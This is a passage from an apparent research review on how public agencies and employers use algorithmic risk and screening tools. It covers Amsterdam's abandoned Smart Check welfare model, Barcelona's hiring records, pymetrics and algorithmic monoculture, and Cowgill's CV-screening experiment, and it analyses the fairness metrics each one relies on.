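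Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the direction in which scores change decisions matters for fairness. In Grimon and Mills's trial, low scores seem to have spared some black children an investigation. In the Douglas County transcripts, no team decided against an investigation because of a low score. If only high scores change decisions, a tool will add investigations for whichever group has more high scores and won't prevent any unnecessary ones.

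Wildeman and his colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but this is limited evidence that scores had little influence. By a rough calculation from their figures, a ten-point rise in the score could go with anything from 60% lower to 80% higher odds of an investigation. The test would also miss an effect like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, where teams chose different children within each range of scores. The conversations are better evidence that scores rarely changed anyone's mind.

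The workers knew researchers were recording them. The meetings also took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and workers may have treated its scores differently once they were used to them. The study doesn't compare how teams discussed families of different races, so it can't show whether the workers' local knowledge corrected the tool's bias or added bias of their own.

### Why judges ignore scores

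The caseworkers followed the procedure and opened the score, then usually kept their original decision. None of them objected to the tool on principle or treated it as a threat to their authority.

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where courts had introduced a sentencing risk score in July 2020. She found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the score and called it "useless," "worthless" and "boring." These words suggest that the judges were unimpressed by the tool rather than afraid of it.

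According to Wildeman and his colleagues, officials may also resist a tool because it threatens their expertise or independence, either by delaying its introduction or by openly discouraging its use. They cite *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin's study of how police and criminal courts received predictive software. Wildeman and his colleagues suggest that caseworkers may have resisted less because the tool was new, and because caseworkers tend to have short careers and less institutional power than judges.

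These reasons call for different remedies. A caseworker who objects that the score leaves out today's allegation might pay more attention to a model that can use it. A judge who finds a score useless might start using it if it gave her information that wasn't already in the file. But greater accuracy won't reassure an official who fears losing control over decisions, and it might make the threat seem more serious. All three would look the same in a log of overrides.

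Officials' goals also affect how they use a tool. Judges in Virginia often departed from a risk score because they wanted to be lenient to young defendants. *Judging Risk* combines the state's sentencing data with research on attitudes to risk assessment to examine why officials so often fail to use such tools consistently, even in a state whose tool others had held up as a national model.

Interviews, unlike transcripts, rely on people's later accounts of their decisions, and people often construct reasons afterwards, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned about managers accused of discrimination. A judge may sincerely say that she ignores the score when it has influenced her a little, or that she considers it when she hardly looks at it. Pruss's interviews are good evidence of what officials think of the tool, but interviews with 23 people can't show what proportion of Pennsylvania's judges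 ignore it, or whether sentencing disparities would differ without it.

If the judges do ignore the tool, the state is paying for something that changes little, and a published fairness audit could lead the public to think the tool affects sentencing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that they had built with unusual care. In 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of it. MIT Technology Review's article is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

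When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an AI system, was meant to take over the caseworker's decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

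The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

They then had to choose a fairness metric. They chose what they called the false positive share:

people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group who applied.

This differs from the false positive rate, which leaves out applicants whose applications did need investigating. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that each group should bear an equal share of it. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first version of the model that show how much depended on this choice.

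| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures also imply that, in these data, the city had labelled the applications of 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones as worth investigating. In everyday practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If past caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the labels would reflect that suspicion, and no metric computed from them would reveal it.

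### Equal in testing, unequal in use

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

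The developers responded by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to past applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications that had turned out to be fine, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics associated with being foreign. In tests of the new version, the city's metric was about equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and for Western and non-Western ones.

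The city then used the reweighted model on real applications for several months in 2023. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | No correction attempted |
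| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had an equal false positive share in testing but not in the pilot. The gap between men and women also reversed, though the city had never tried to remove it.

Testing had already revealed other problems. Reweighting had widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and had increased the model's bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not included in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fairness to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

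### What could have caused the reversal

One possible cause is a shift in the data. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applications that are in order, so it can change even if the false positive rate doesn't. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group's applications in data like those in the first table, where 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applications were in order. Its false positive rates would be 37.5% for non-Dutch and 28.3% for Dutch applications. If 93% of both groups' applications are in order once the model is in use, the same rates give unequal false positive shares of 34.9% and 26.3%.

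But in this example the gap reappears at the expense of non-Dutch applicants, whereas in the pilot it was at the expense of Dutch applicants. The lower rate of problem applications therefore can't explain the pilot's gap unless something else also changed, such as the kinds of people applying. Lighthouse Reports similarly attributed the excess flags to a threshold set too low for real applicants, but found the new bias harder to explain.

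The institution's response is another possibility, though not the kind of response that made Tool 1 backfire in the worked example. The city's metric was based on the model's flags, so staff overrides could not change it. But investigators decided which flags counted as wrong, and their decisions had consequences for applicants during the pilot but not during testing. If this made investigators more willing to clear Dutch applicants, more flags on those applicants would count as wrong without any change in the model. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

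The reversal may also be partly due to chance. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 11% of women and 9% of men, a two-point gap with a margin of error of about three points either way. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the model had wrongly flagged at least a fifth of all applicants. This fits the city's own evaluation, which called the bias analysis inconclusive, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the project.

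Even if the gap in wrong flags was real, the gap in needless investigations might have been different. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, explains that one employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated if it did, and a third made the final decision. The first employee could therefore clear a wrongly flagged applicant before anyone asked for bank statements. The city had chosen its metric because investigations cause harm, but measuring that harm would require counting investigations by group.

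### The decision to stop

The people Smart Check would have screened opposed it well before the pilot, through Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the model to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that there was too little democratic control over such algorithms. It also argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

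The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. This addressed the complaints about those variables, but the model still processed every applicant's data to find a small number of cases. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one told reporters that officials were informing the councillors, not asking them to vote.

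In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test for about another year. By then, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly.

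Whether the city was right to stop depends partly on how well the model performed, and the sources disagree about this. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved one. If so, the city had little reason to keep it, whatever its effect on different groups. But the city concluded in its evaluation that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. If that is right, the case for stopping depends much more on bias, and the city would have needed to compare the model's bias with that of its caseworkers.

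That comparison is hard to make. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no baseline. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications. Both accounts may be partly right, because an employee checked the applications the model had flagged, according to the Algorithm Register. But an employee who knows the model has flagged an application isn't judging it independently, and such checks don't show whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

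After stopping the pilot, the city went back to having caseworkers screen applications. Its analysis had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to this process was also a decision. The city had required certainty that the model did not discriminate but did not require this of its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

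The Participation Council objected on other grounds. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, told reporters that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and officials' distrust of claimants, two problems that a better screening model would not have changed.

### What a procurement tender leaves out

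Amsterdam's officials wrote down a fairness metric and the steps that staff would take after a flag. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines a project in which the agency had specified much less. The Dutch public employment service, UWV, had published a tender for software to match jobseekers with vacancies by skill. Six of the tender's 17 documents described what the system had to do.

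The researchers use the word "misabstraction" for a description that omits something important about the place where people will use a system, so that the finished product causes trouble there. They found four examples in the tender:

- UWV wrote that the system would improve the quality of matches, but didn't specify how anyone would measure quality, either overall or for different groups.
- Caseworkers could suggest changes to the matching, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the system had made a match.
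- The design included no way for jobseekers to complain about their recommendations.
- The documents covered privacy law in detail but did not mention non-discrimination law.

These omissions could make one another worse. A supplier that delivers exactly what UWV requested has no contractual reason to check whether the software recommends worse jobs to women. If it does, caseworkers who can't see the reasons for a match may not notice the pattern, and a jobseeker who does notice will have no channel designed for reporting it. In the scheme that Kulynych and colleagues borrowed from software engineering, the agency should state its assumptions about the world in the tender. If the supplier isn't told about the caseworkers and jobseekers, it can meet the specification and still deliver an unfair system.

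The study provides evidence only about documents, because UWV had not yet had the system built. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that UWV may already have a complaints procedure elsewhere, and that it may intend to follow non-discrimination law without saying so in a tender. A single tender also cannot show how often public agencies make such omissions.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that filling these gaps would not have guaranteed a fair system. But because the city had committed to a metric and kept results by group, outsiders could identify which fairness result fell short. If UWV's software turned out to favour some jobseekers over others, nobody could point to a standard in the tender that it had failed to meet.

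## Hiring records across a whole pipeline and across many employers

Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, has for years used commercial software to fill vacancies, and its records let an outsider follow candidates from registration to hiring. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

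### Seven stages in Barcelona

The agency finds candidates with TalentClue, a platform for searching jobseekers' profiles. A vacancy goes through seven stages:

1. An employer submits the vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs a search in TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
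6. The analyst reviews these profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

Nobody records the search keywords, the profiles a search left out, or the reasons for a shortlist. Analysts can filter by sex and age, but nobody logs whether they do. The agency doesn't know how the platform matches and ranks people, because the vendor keeps that secret.

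Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists look less equal for some jobs.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
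| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The figures for mid-salary and full-time jobs both count as adverse impact. Women were also at a disadvantage before shortlisting. The searches matched them with vacancies whose minimum salary averaged €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and the average was higher for men in 15 of 20 sectors. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

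Galdón-Clavell argues, correctly, that this system would have passed an audit of overall hiring rates, but the contrast comes partly from comparing hiring with shortlisting. Overall shortlisting rates weren't equal, so an auditor who looked at shortlists would have seen a gap without dividing the vacancies by salary. If analysts shortlisted women less often and employers still hired them about as often as men, employers must have accepted a larger share of the women they saw. Perhaps analysts held women to a higher standard, or women were more often shortlisted for jobs that are easier to get. The hiring figures may also be incomplete, because the agency doesn't systematically find out what employers decide.

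### What the Barcelona data can't explain

The records don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so nobody can check whether the men and women competing for a mid-salary job were equally suitable. Some of the gap between men and women could come from differences in education. Women were more likely to have degrees, and analysts shortlisted candidates with degrees about 40% less often than high-school graduates, possibly because many of the vacancies were for entry-level work. Gender is also missing from 24% of the records.

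People over 55 are absent from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell mentions that they may not register with the agency, or that someone may have removed them while preparing the dataset. The second seems quite likely to me, because some older candidates would still appear at the registration stage even if analysts and employers were very prejudiced.

The shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the system that would explain it. But the share of all candidates who were shortlisted also halved, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. If about as many men as women applied, the women's rate was roughly 0.69 of the men's in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have fallen to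 about 3.3 points. So women's relative position seems to have improved, but by less than the drop from 6.5 to 1.3 points suggests.

This is a good argument against relying on a single audit, since auditors in 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions about the same system. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies monitor their systems continuously, with support from outside evaluators. She used the method of her employer, Eticas, which carries out such audits and so could benefit if agencies took her advice.

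The study can't separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. TalentClue may have returned a balanced set of profiles and the analysts chosen unevenly, or the analysts may have partly corrected a skewed search.

### How pooling hides a gap

A hiring software vendor's records cover many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through short online games. The games are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

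The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants, the lowest of any group, was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result.

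These rates pool every position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, explains that a tool could favour black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavour them for finance jobs, and the two would cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even when the tool doesn't favour black applicants for any job, as these invented figures show.

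| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants have a higher acceptance rate in the pooled figures because most of them applied for the job that accepts most people. The pooled figures don't show the disadvantage faced by the 100 who applied for finance jobs. An auditor who merges a vendor's data across employers, as the official example for New York City's audit law appears to do, would find nothing wrong.

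Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62% after correcting for the number of tests (17.6% without the correction). These positions received about 26% of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received about 15% of their applications. If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended about 41,000 more of their applications.

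The test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and a small group can do best by luck. But the same test flagged only 4 of 877 positions for white applicants and 6 of 748 for Hispanic applicants, so luck can't explain most of the 82. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants gave no information about race and many positions had too few who did.

The vendor tries to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact in training. As in Amsterdam, passing a check before launch did not guarantee equal results among real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the scores predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so their findings don't show that any employer broke the law.

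### Rejected everywhere

As in the simulated loan market, applying elsewhere helps less if the next employer uses the same software. By May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies by revenue used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Its most feared result is systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected everywhere they apply.

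At pymetrics, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant could get exactly the same score at two companies. Even when the models differed, the information they used was mostly the same, because the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if an applicant's result at one position said nothing about the result at the next. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the chance of being rejected by all of them is then

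(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

The researchers calculated the chance that all of an applicant's applications would fail if the decisions were independent, and averaged it over all applicants with the same number of applications. A rough version of this calculation uses the models' average selection rate of 58.2% for every application. At that rate, about 3% (0.418⁴) of applicants with four applications would be rejected every time, but the observed figure was 10%. For applicants with ten applications, the expected figure is about 0.02%, and the observed figure was 4%.

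The 4% has attracted the most attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people who were rejected by all ten. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers about 3,600 of nearly 36,000 people. The data can't show a pattern of rejections for the 84% of applicants who applied to only one pymetrics position. They presumably applied elsewhere too, but the data don't include those applications.

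The researchers compared this with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The formula for independent decisions predicted the rate of systemic rejection well in that experiment, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

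I don't think the comparison supports so strong a conclusion. The experimenters designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ways that any competent employer would notice. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 90% chance of passing each screen, the other half have a 26% chance, and every employer uses its own separate method. The average pass rate is 58%, close to the rate at pymetrics, but about 2.5% of applicants would fail ten screens in a row. The formula would predict 0.02%. So far more applicants can be rejected everywhere than the formula predicts, even when employers share no software. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and couldn't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

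### Applying to more jobs

Software makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 applicants. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about 10.5%.

Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each applicant, they listed the models used for the jobs that person had applied to, then added every model that had screened anyone who had applied to one of the same jobs. The lists averaged 145 models. The researchers then drew models at random from each list. An applicant had to be screened by 25 models before the risk of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

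The least successful applicants have a harder time than the average suggests. If the least successful applicant chose at random among all 495 models, there would be about a one-in-three chance that ten applications would all fail, and about a 6% chance that 25 would. A recommendation only gets an applicant to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

### Why firms might choose a worse system

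The theory of monoculture predates these data. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can each sensibly choose the most accurate algorithm and end up with worse staff overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises their model, in which two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own method or a more accurate one available to both.

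In an invented example, two firms are hiring from a very large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. The shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Each firm's own method does so 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A method that fails to identify her has almost no chance of picking her by luck. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
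|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own method | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 52.5% | 35.0% |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their own methods. If the shared algorithm leads one firm to overlook her, the other overlooks her too, whereas a separate method would have given her another chance.

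Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned about candidates than firms. Their 2022 paper on "algorithmic leviathans" objects to systems that shut the same people out of opportunities across a whole sector. In later work, Creel argues that those people could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion without moving it to others. Her preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their screening.

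### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan, the second of whom also co-wrote the 2021 model, think most of the worry about exclusion is mistaken. They mainly argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose among applicants. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm can also still be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up gets the next job.

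A shared algorithm might still exclude an entire racial group by ranking all its members last, which ninety separate algorithms are unlikely to do at once. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can exclude people in other ways. Someone whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite. Which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If all of them are extremely biased against one group or another, using a variety of them is safer. If none is, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias in one algorithm is easier to find and correct than bias spread over many.

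Creel says that an applicant whom software screens out never had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs had no chance at the start of the season. They also doubt that reaching a human recruiter helps an applicant much if no job follows, although they concede that an interview can be useful practice.

Another worry is that monoculture leaves the same people out of work year after year. One reply is that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings would change. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly, even when their rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

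They respond similarly to the complaint that people can't improve their prospects when one algorithm judges them everywhere. They say this complaint applies only to a caricature of monoculture, in which scores depend on things a candidate can't change. And when persistence helps because employers use different methods, it helps most the people who have the means to send many applications.

They take objections about information more seriously. Separate algorithms bring more independent evidence to the market, and in simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms using them hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate algorithm. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did better than either, but building it would require collecting everything the separate firms know, which may cost too much. The advantage of separate algorithms also shrinks if they make the same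 mistakes, as they may when developers train them on similar data.

The objection they find most compelling is that firms sharing the same information may learn less, because an employer, like a lender, sees results only for the people it accepts. If every firm has the same mistaken low estimate of a candidate, nobody may ever discover the mistake. In their simulations, firms with separate information did learn more and hire better over time, although pooling all the information again did at least about as well. They also cite evidence from a large company that an algorithm designed to try out uncertain candidates picked a more diverse group than one that chose the candidates with the highest estimates.

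### How far the reply answers the pymetrics findings

The argument about the number of jobs rules out one reading of the pymetrics results, that needing 25 applications instead of 10 puts more people out of work overall. Models with a fixed cutoff can recommend any number of people, but the employer has a fixed number of vacancies, so if one more applicant gets through and is hired, someone else isn't.

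Hedden and Raghavan study an extreme case in which algorithms rank every candidate and make every hiring decision, and everyone applies everywhere. This case is less informative about how long unlucky candidates spend looking, because real people apply to a few places at a time and each application takes effort. Two markets can have the same unemployment rate but very different distributions of that effort.

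The stored game results also bring pymetrics close to the caricature. For 330 days, nothing an applicant learns or does will change the data the models use to score him. After four rejections, he can still apply for a different kind of job, since the models differ, but he can't improve his game results. The vendor could easily let people play again sooner, though they might get better at the games without getting better at the job.

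To settle whether monoculture keeps the same people out of work, researchers would need records of who got jobs, and when. The pymetrics data don't cover anything after the recommendation.

### A CV screener with a baseline

In the Stanford summary, the researchers say that these hiring tools "increase racial bias". Their data show unequal results but can't show an increase, because they never observed the same employers hiring without the tool. A model with an impact ratio of 0.7 would be an improvement if the recruiters' ratio had been 0.6 before it was introduced. The Barcelona study also found unequal results, but it couldn't measure the effect of introducing the platform either, because its records begin with the platform already in use.

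An experiment at a large company did have such a baseline. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied an algorithm that screened CVs for software engineering jobs. Its developers had trained it on several years of applications to predict who would get an offer. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these automatically got an interview, and the company's human screeners reviewed the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

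Random assignment let Cowgill study the people whom the algorithm liked and the screeners would have rejected. They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were also more productive, judging by how much code they added and deleted. The gains came from what Cowgill calls non-traditional candidates, such as people without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. He reports that the algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. The CCC report used an earlier version of this research as its example of a tool that reduced discrimination.

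It seems odd that an algorithm trained on biased decisions would correct them. Cowgill explains it by the inconsistency of human screeners, who sometimes interview people they would normally turn down. Suppose screeners repeatedly choose between a traditional candidate with a 20% chance of passing the interview and a non-traditional one with a 60% chance. Because of their bias, they choose the non-traditional candidate only 30% of the time. The algorithm's training data record who got an offer, and everyone without an interview counts as a failure. The success rates in the data are therefore

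0.30 × 0.60 = 18% for non-traditional candidates, and

0.70 × 0.20 = 14% for traditional ones.

The algorithm learns to prefer the non-traditional candidates and always chooses them. But if the screeners had chosen them only 20% of the time, the rates would be 12% and 16%. The algorithm would always choose the traditional candidate, and non-traditional candidates, who used to have a small chance, would have none. The turning point in this example is 25%. So the same software could reduce bias at one company and entrench it at another, depending on how consistently biased the screeners had been.

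Pymetrics trains its models on an employer's current staff, so if the employer has rarely hired a certain kind of person, the model has very few examples from which to learn that such people do well.

Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by its weights. An algorithm that subtracts points for inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if the human screeners had penalised them more. In his experiment, the weight on a characteristic and the effect on people who had it often had opposite signs.

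This result should be treated with caution because the experiment covered one job at one location, and the algorithm could only add interviews. Candidates the screeners favoured kept their interviews even when the algorithm disagreed, whereas some would lose them if a company replaced its screeners altogether. The 2020 paper is also an unfinished draft. Some figures are still placeholders, and the section meant to compare different kinds of candidates is empty, so the claims about non-traditional candidates, women and minorities rest on the abstract and introduction. Cowgill's CV from May 2026 (Cowgill, 2026) does not list the paper among his selected publications or those under review.

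## Methods for evaluating the tool and the institution together

The Barcelona records showed roughly where women fell behind men but not what the platform had changed, while Cowgill's experiment measured a change at only one step of hiring. Judging a tool together with its institution requires both kinds of information and some agreement about which results matter. Researchers have proposed methods for all three, but only some have been tried in a working court or agency.

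### What evaluators measure now

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews 257 computing papers and lists 791 measures for checking an AI system against ethical principles. Of the 367 fairness measures, 321 (87.5%) assess the model or its output.

They borrow a distinction from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a loan model that approves one group less often, and a harm is the resulting injury or loss to people, such as losing a home. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with any criterion for a good or bad result, and few of those papers discussed where a threshold should lie. An agency that took a measure from the list would usually have to set its own threshold for concern.

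The search covered only computing venues, so it will have missed most of the trials and before-and-after studies that economists and criminologists publish elsewhere. The count therefore covers what computer scientists have built to measure fairness and leaves out much of what other fields have measured.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers. At the capability layer, developers test the system itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, researchers watch people use the system to see whether it works equally well for different users and whether they rely on it too much. At the systemic impact layer, researchers look for effects on an economy, a public institution or something smaller, such as the care a hospital provides. In the paper's example, whether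 a chatbot makes factual errors is a question about capability, whether its users believe the errors is a question about interaction, and whether the public loses trust in shared sources of news is a question about systemic impact.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of by October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few tested the other two layers. Even topics with many evaluations were covered narrowly. For example, 17% of the 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups covered links between occupations and just two genders.

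The layers help evaluators notice what nobody has tested, but they are less helpful when the results conflict, as they would for Tool 1 in the bail example, which gives even-handed advice but leads to less equal decisions. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that systemic effects are hard to measure, because societies are noisy and some effects appear only once very many people use a system.

A company that supplies a general-purpose model can't know every use its customers will find for it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the work between providers, who supply models, and deployers, who build them into products or office routines, and considers fairness at the levels of model, system and society. For example, speech recognition software makes more mistakes with speakers of African American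 Vernacular English, and a provider can measure this at the model level. At the system level, if a court uses the software for transcripts, those mistakes can enter the official record and affect rulings. Only somebody close to the court can study those effects. At the society level, researchers would examine whether many such decisions together reduce a group's access to justice.

Raman and colleagues deliberately set no target, such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. Their plan is to collect information. Providers would research how their development choices affect fairness later on and disclose whom they supply. Deployers would disclose information about their users and run evaluations at the different levels. The researchers concede that transparency may not prevent harm if people have no means of redress.

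### Judge alone, tool alone, judge with tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about a risk score: whether it predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Like the New York bail researchers before them, they compare these questions to the stages of drug testing. Checking the score's predictions is like the earliest trials, which test a drug for basic safety. Comparing the score with unaided judges is like a phase 2 trial against a placebo or current treatment. Giving judges the score and measuring the results is like phase 3.

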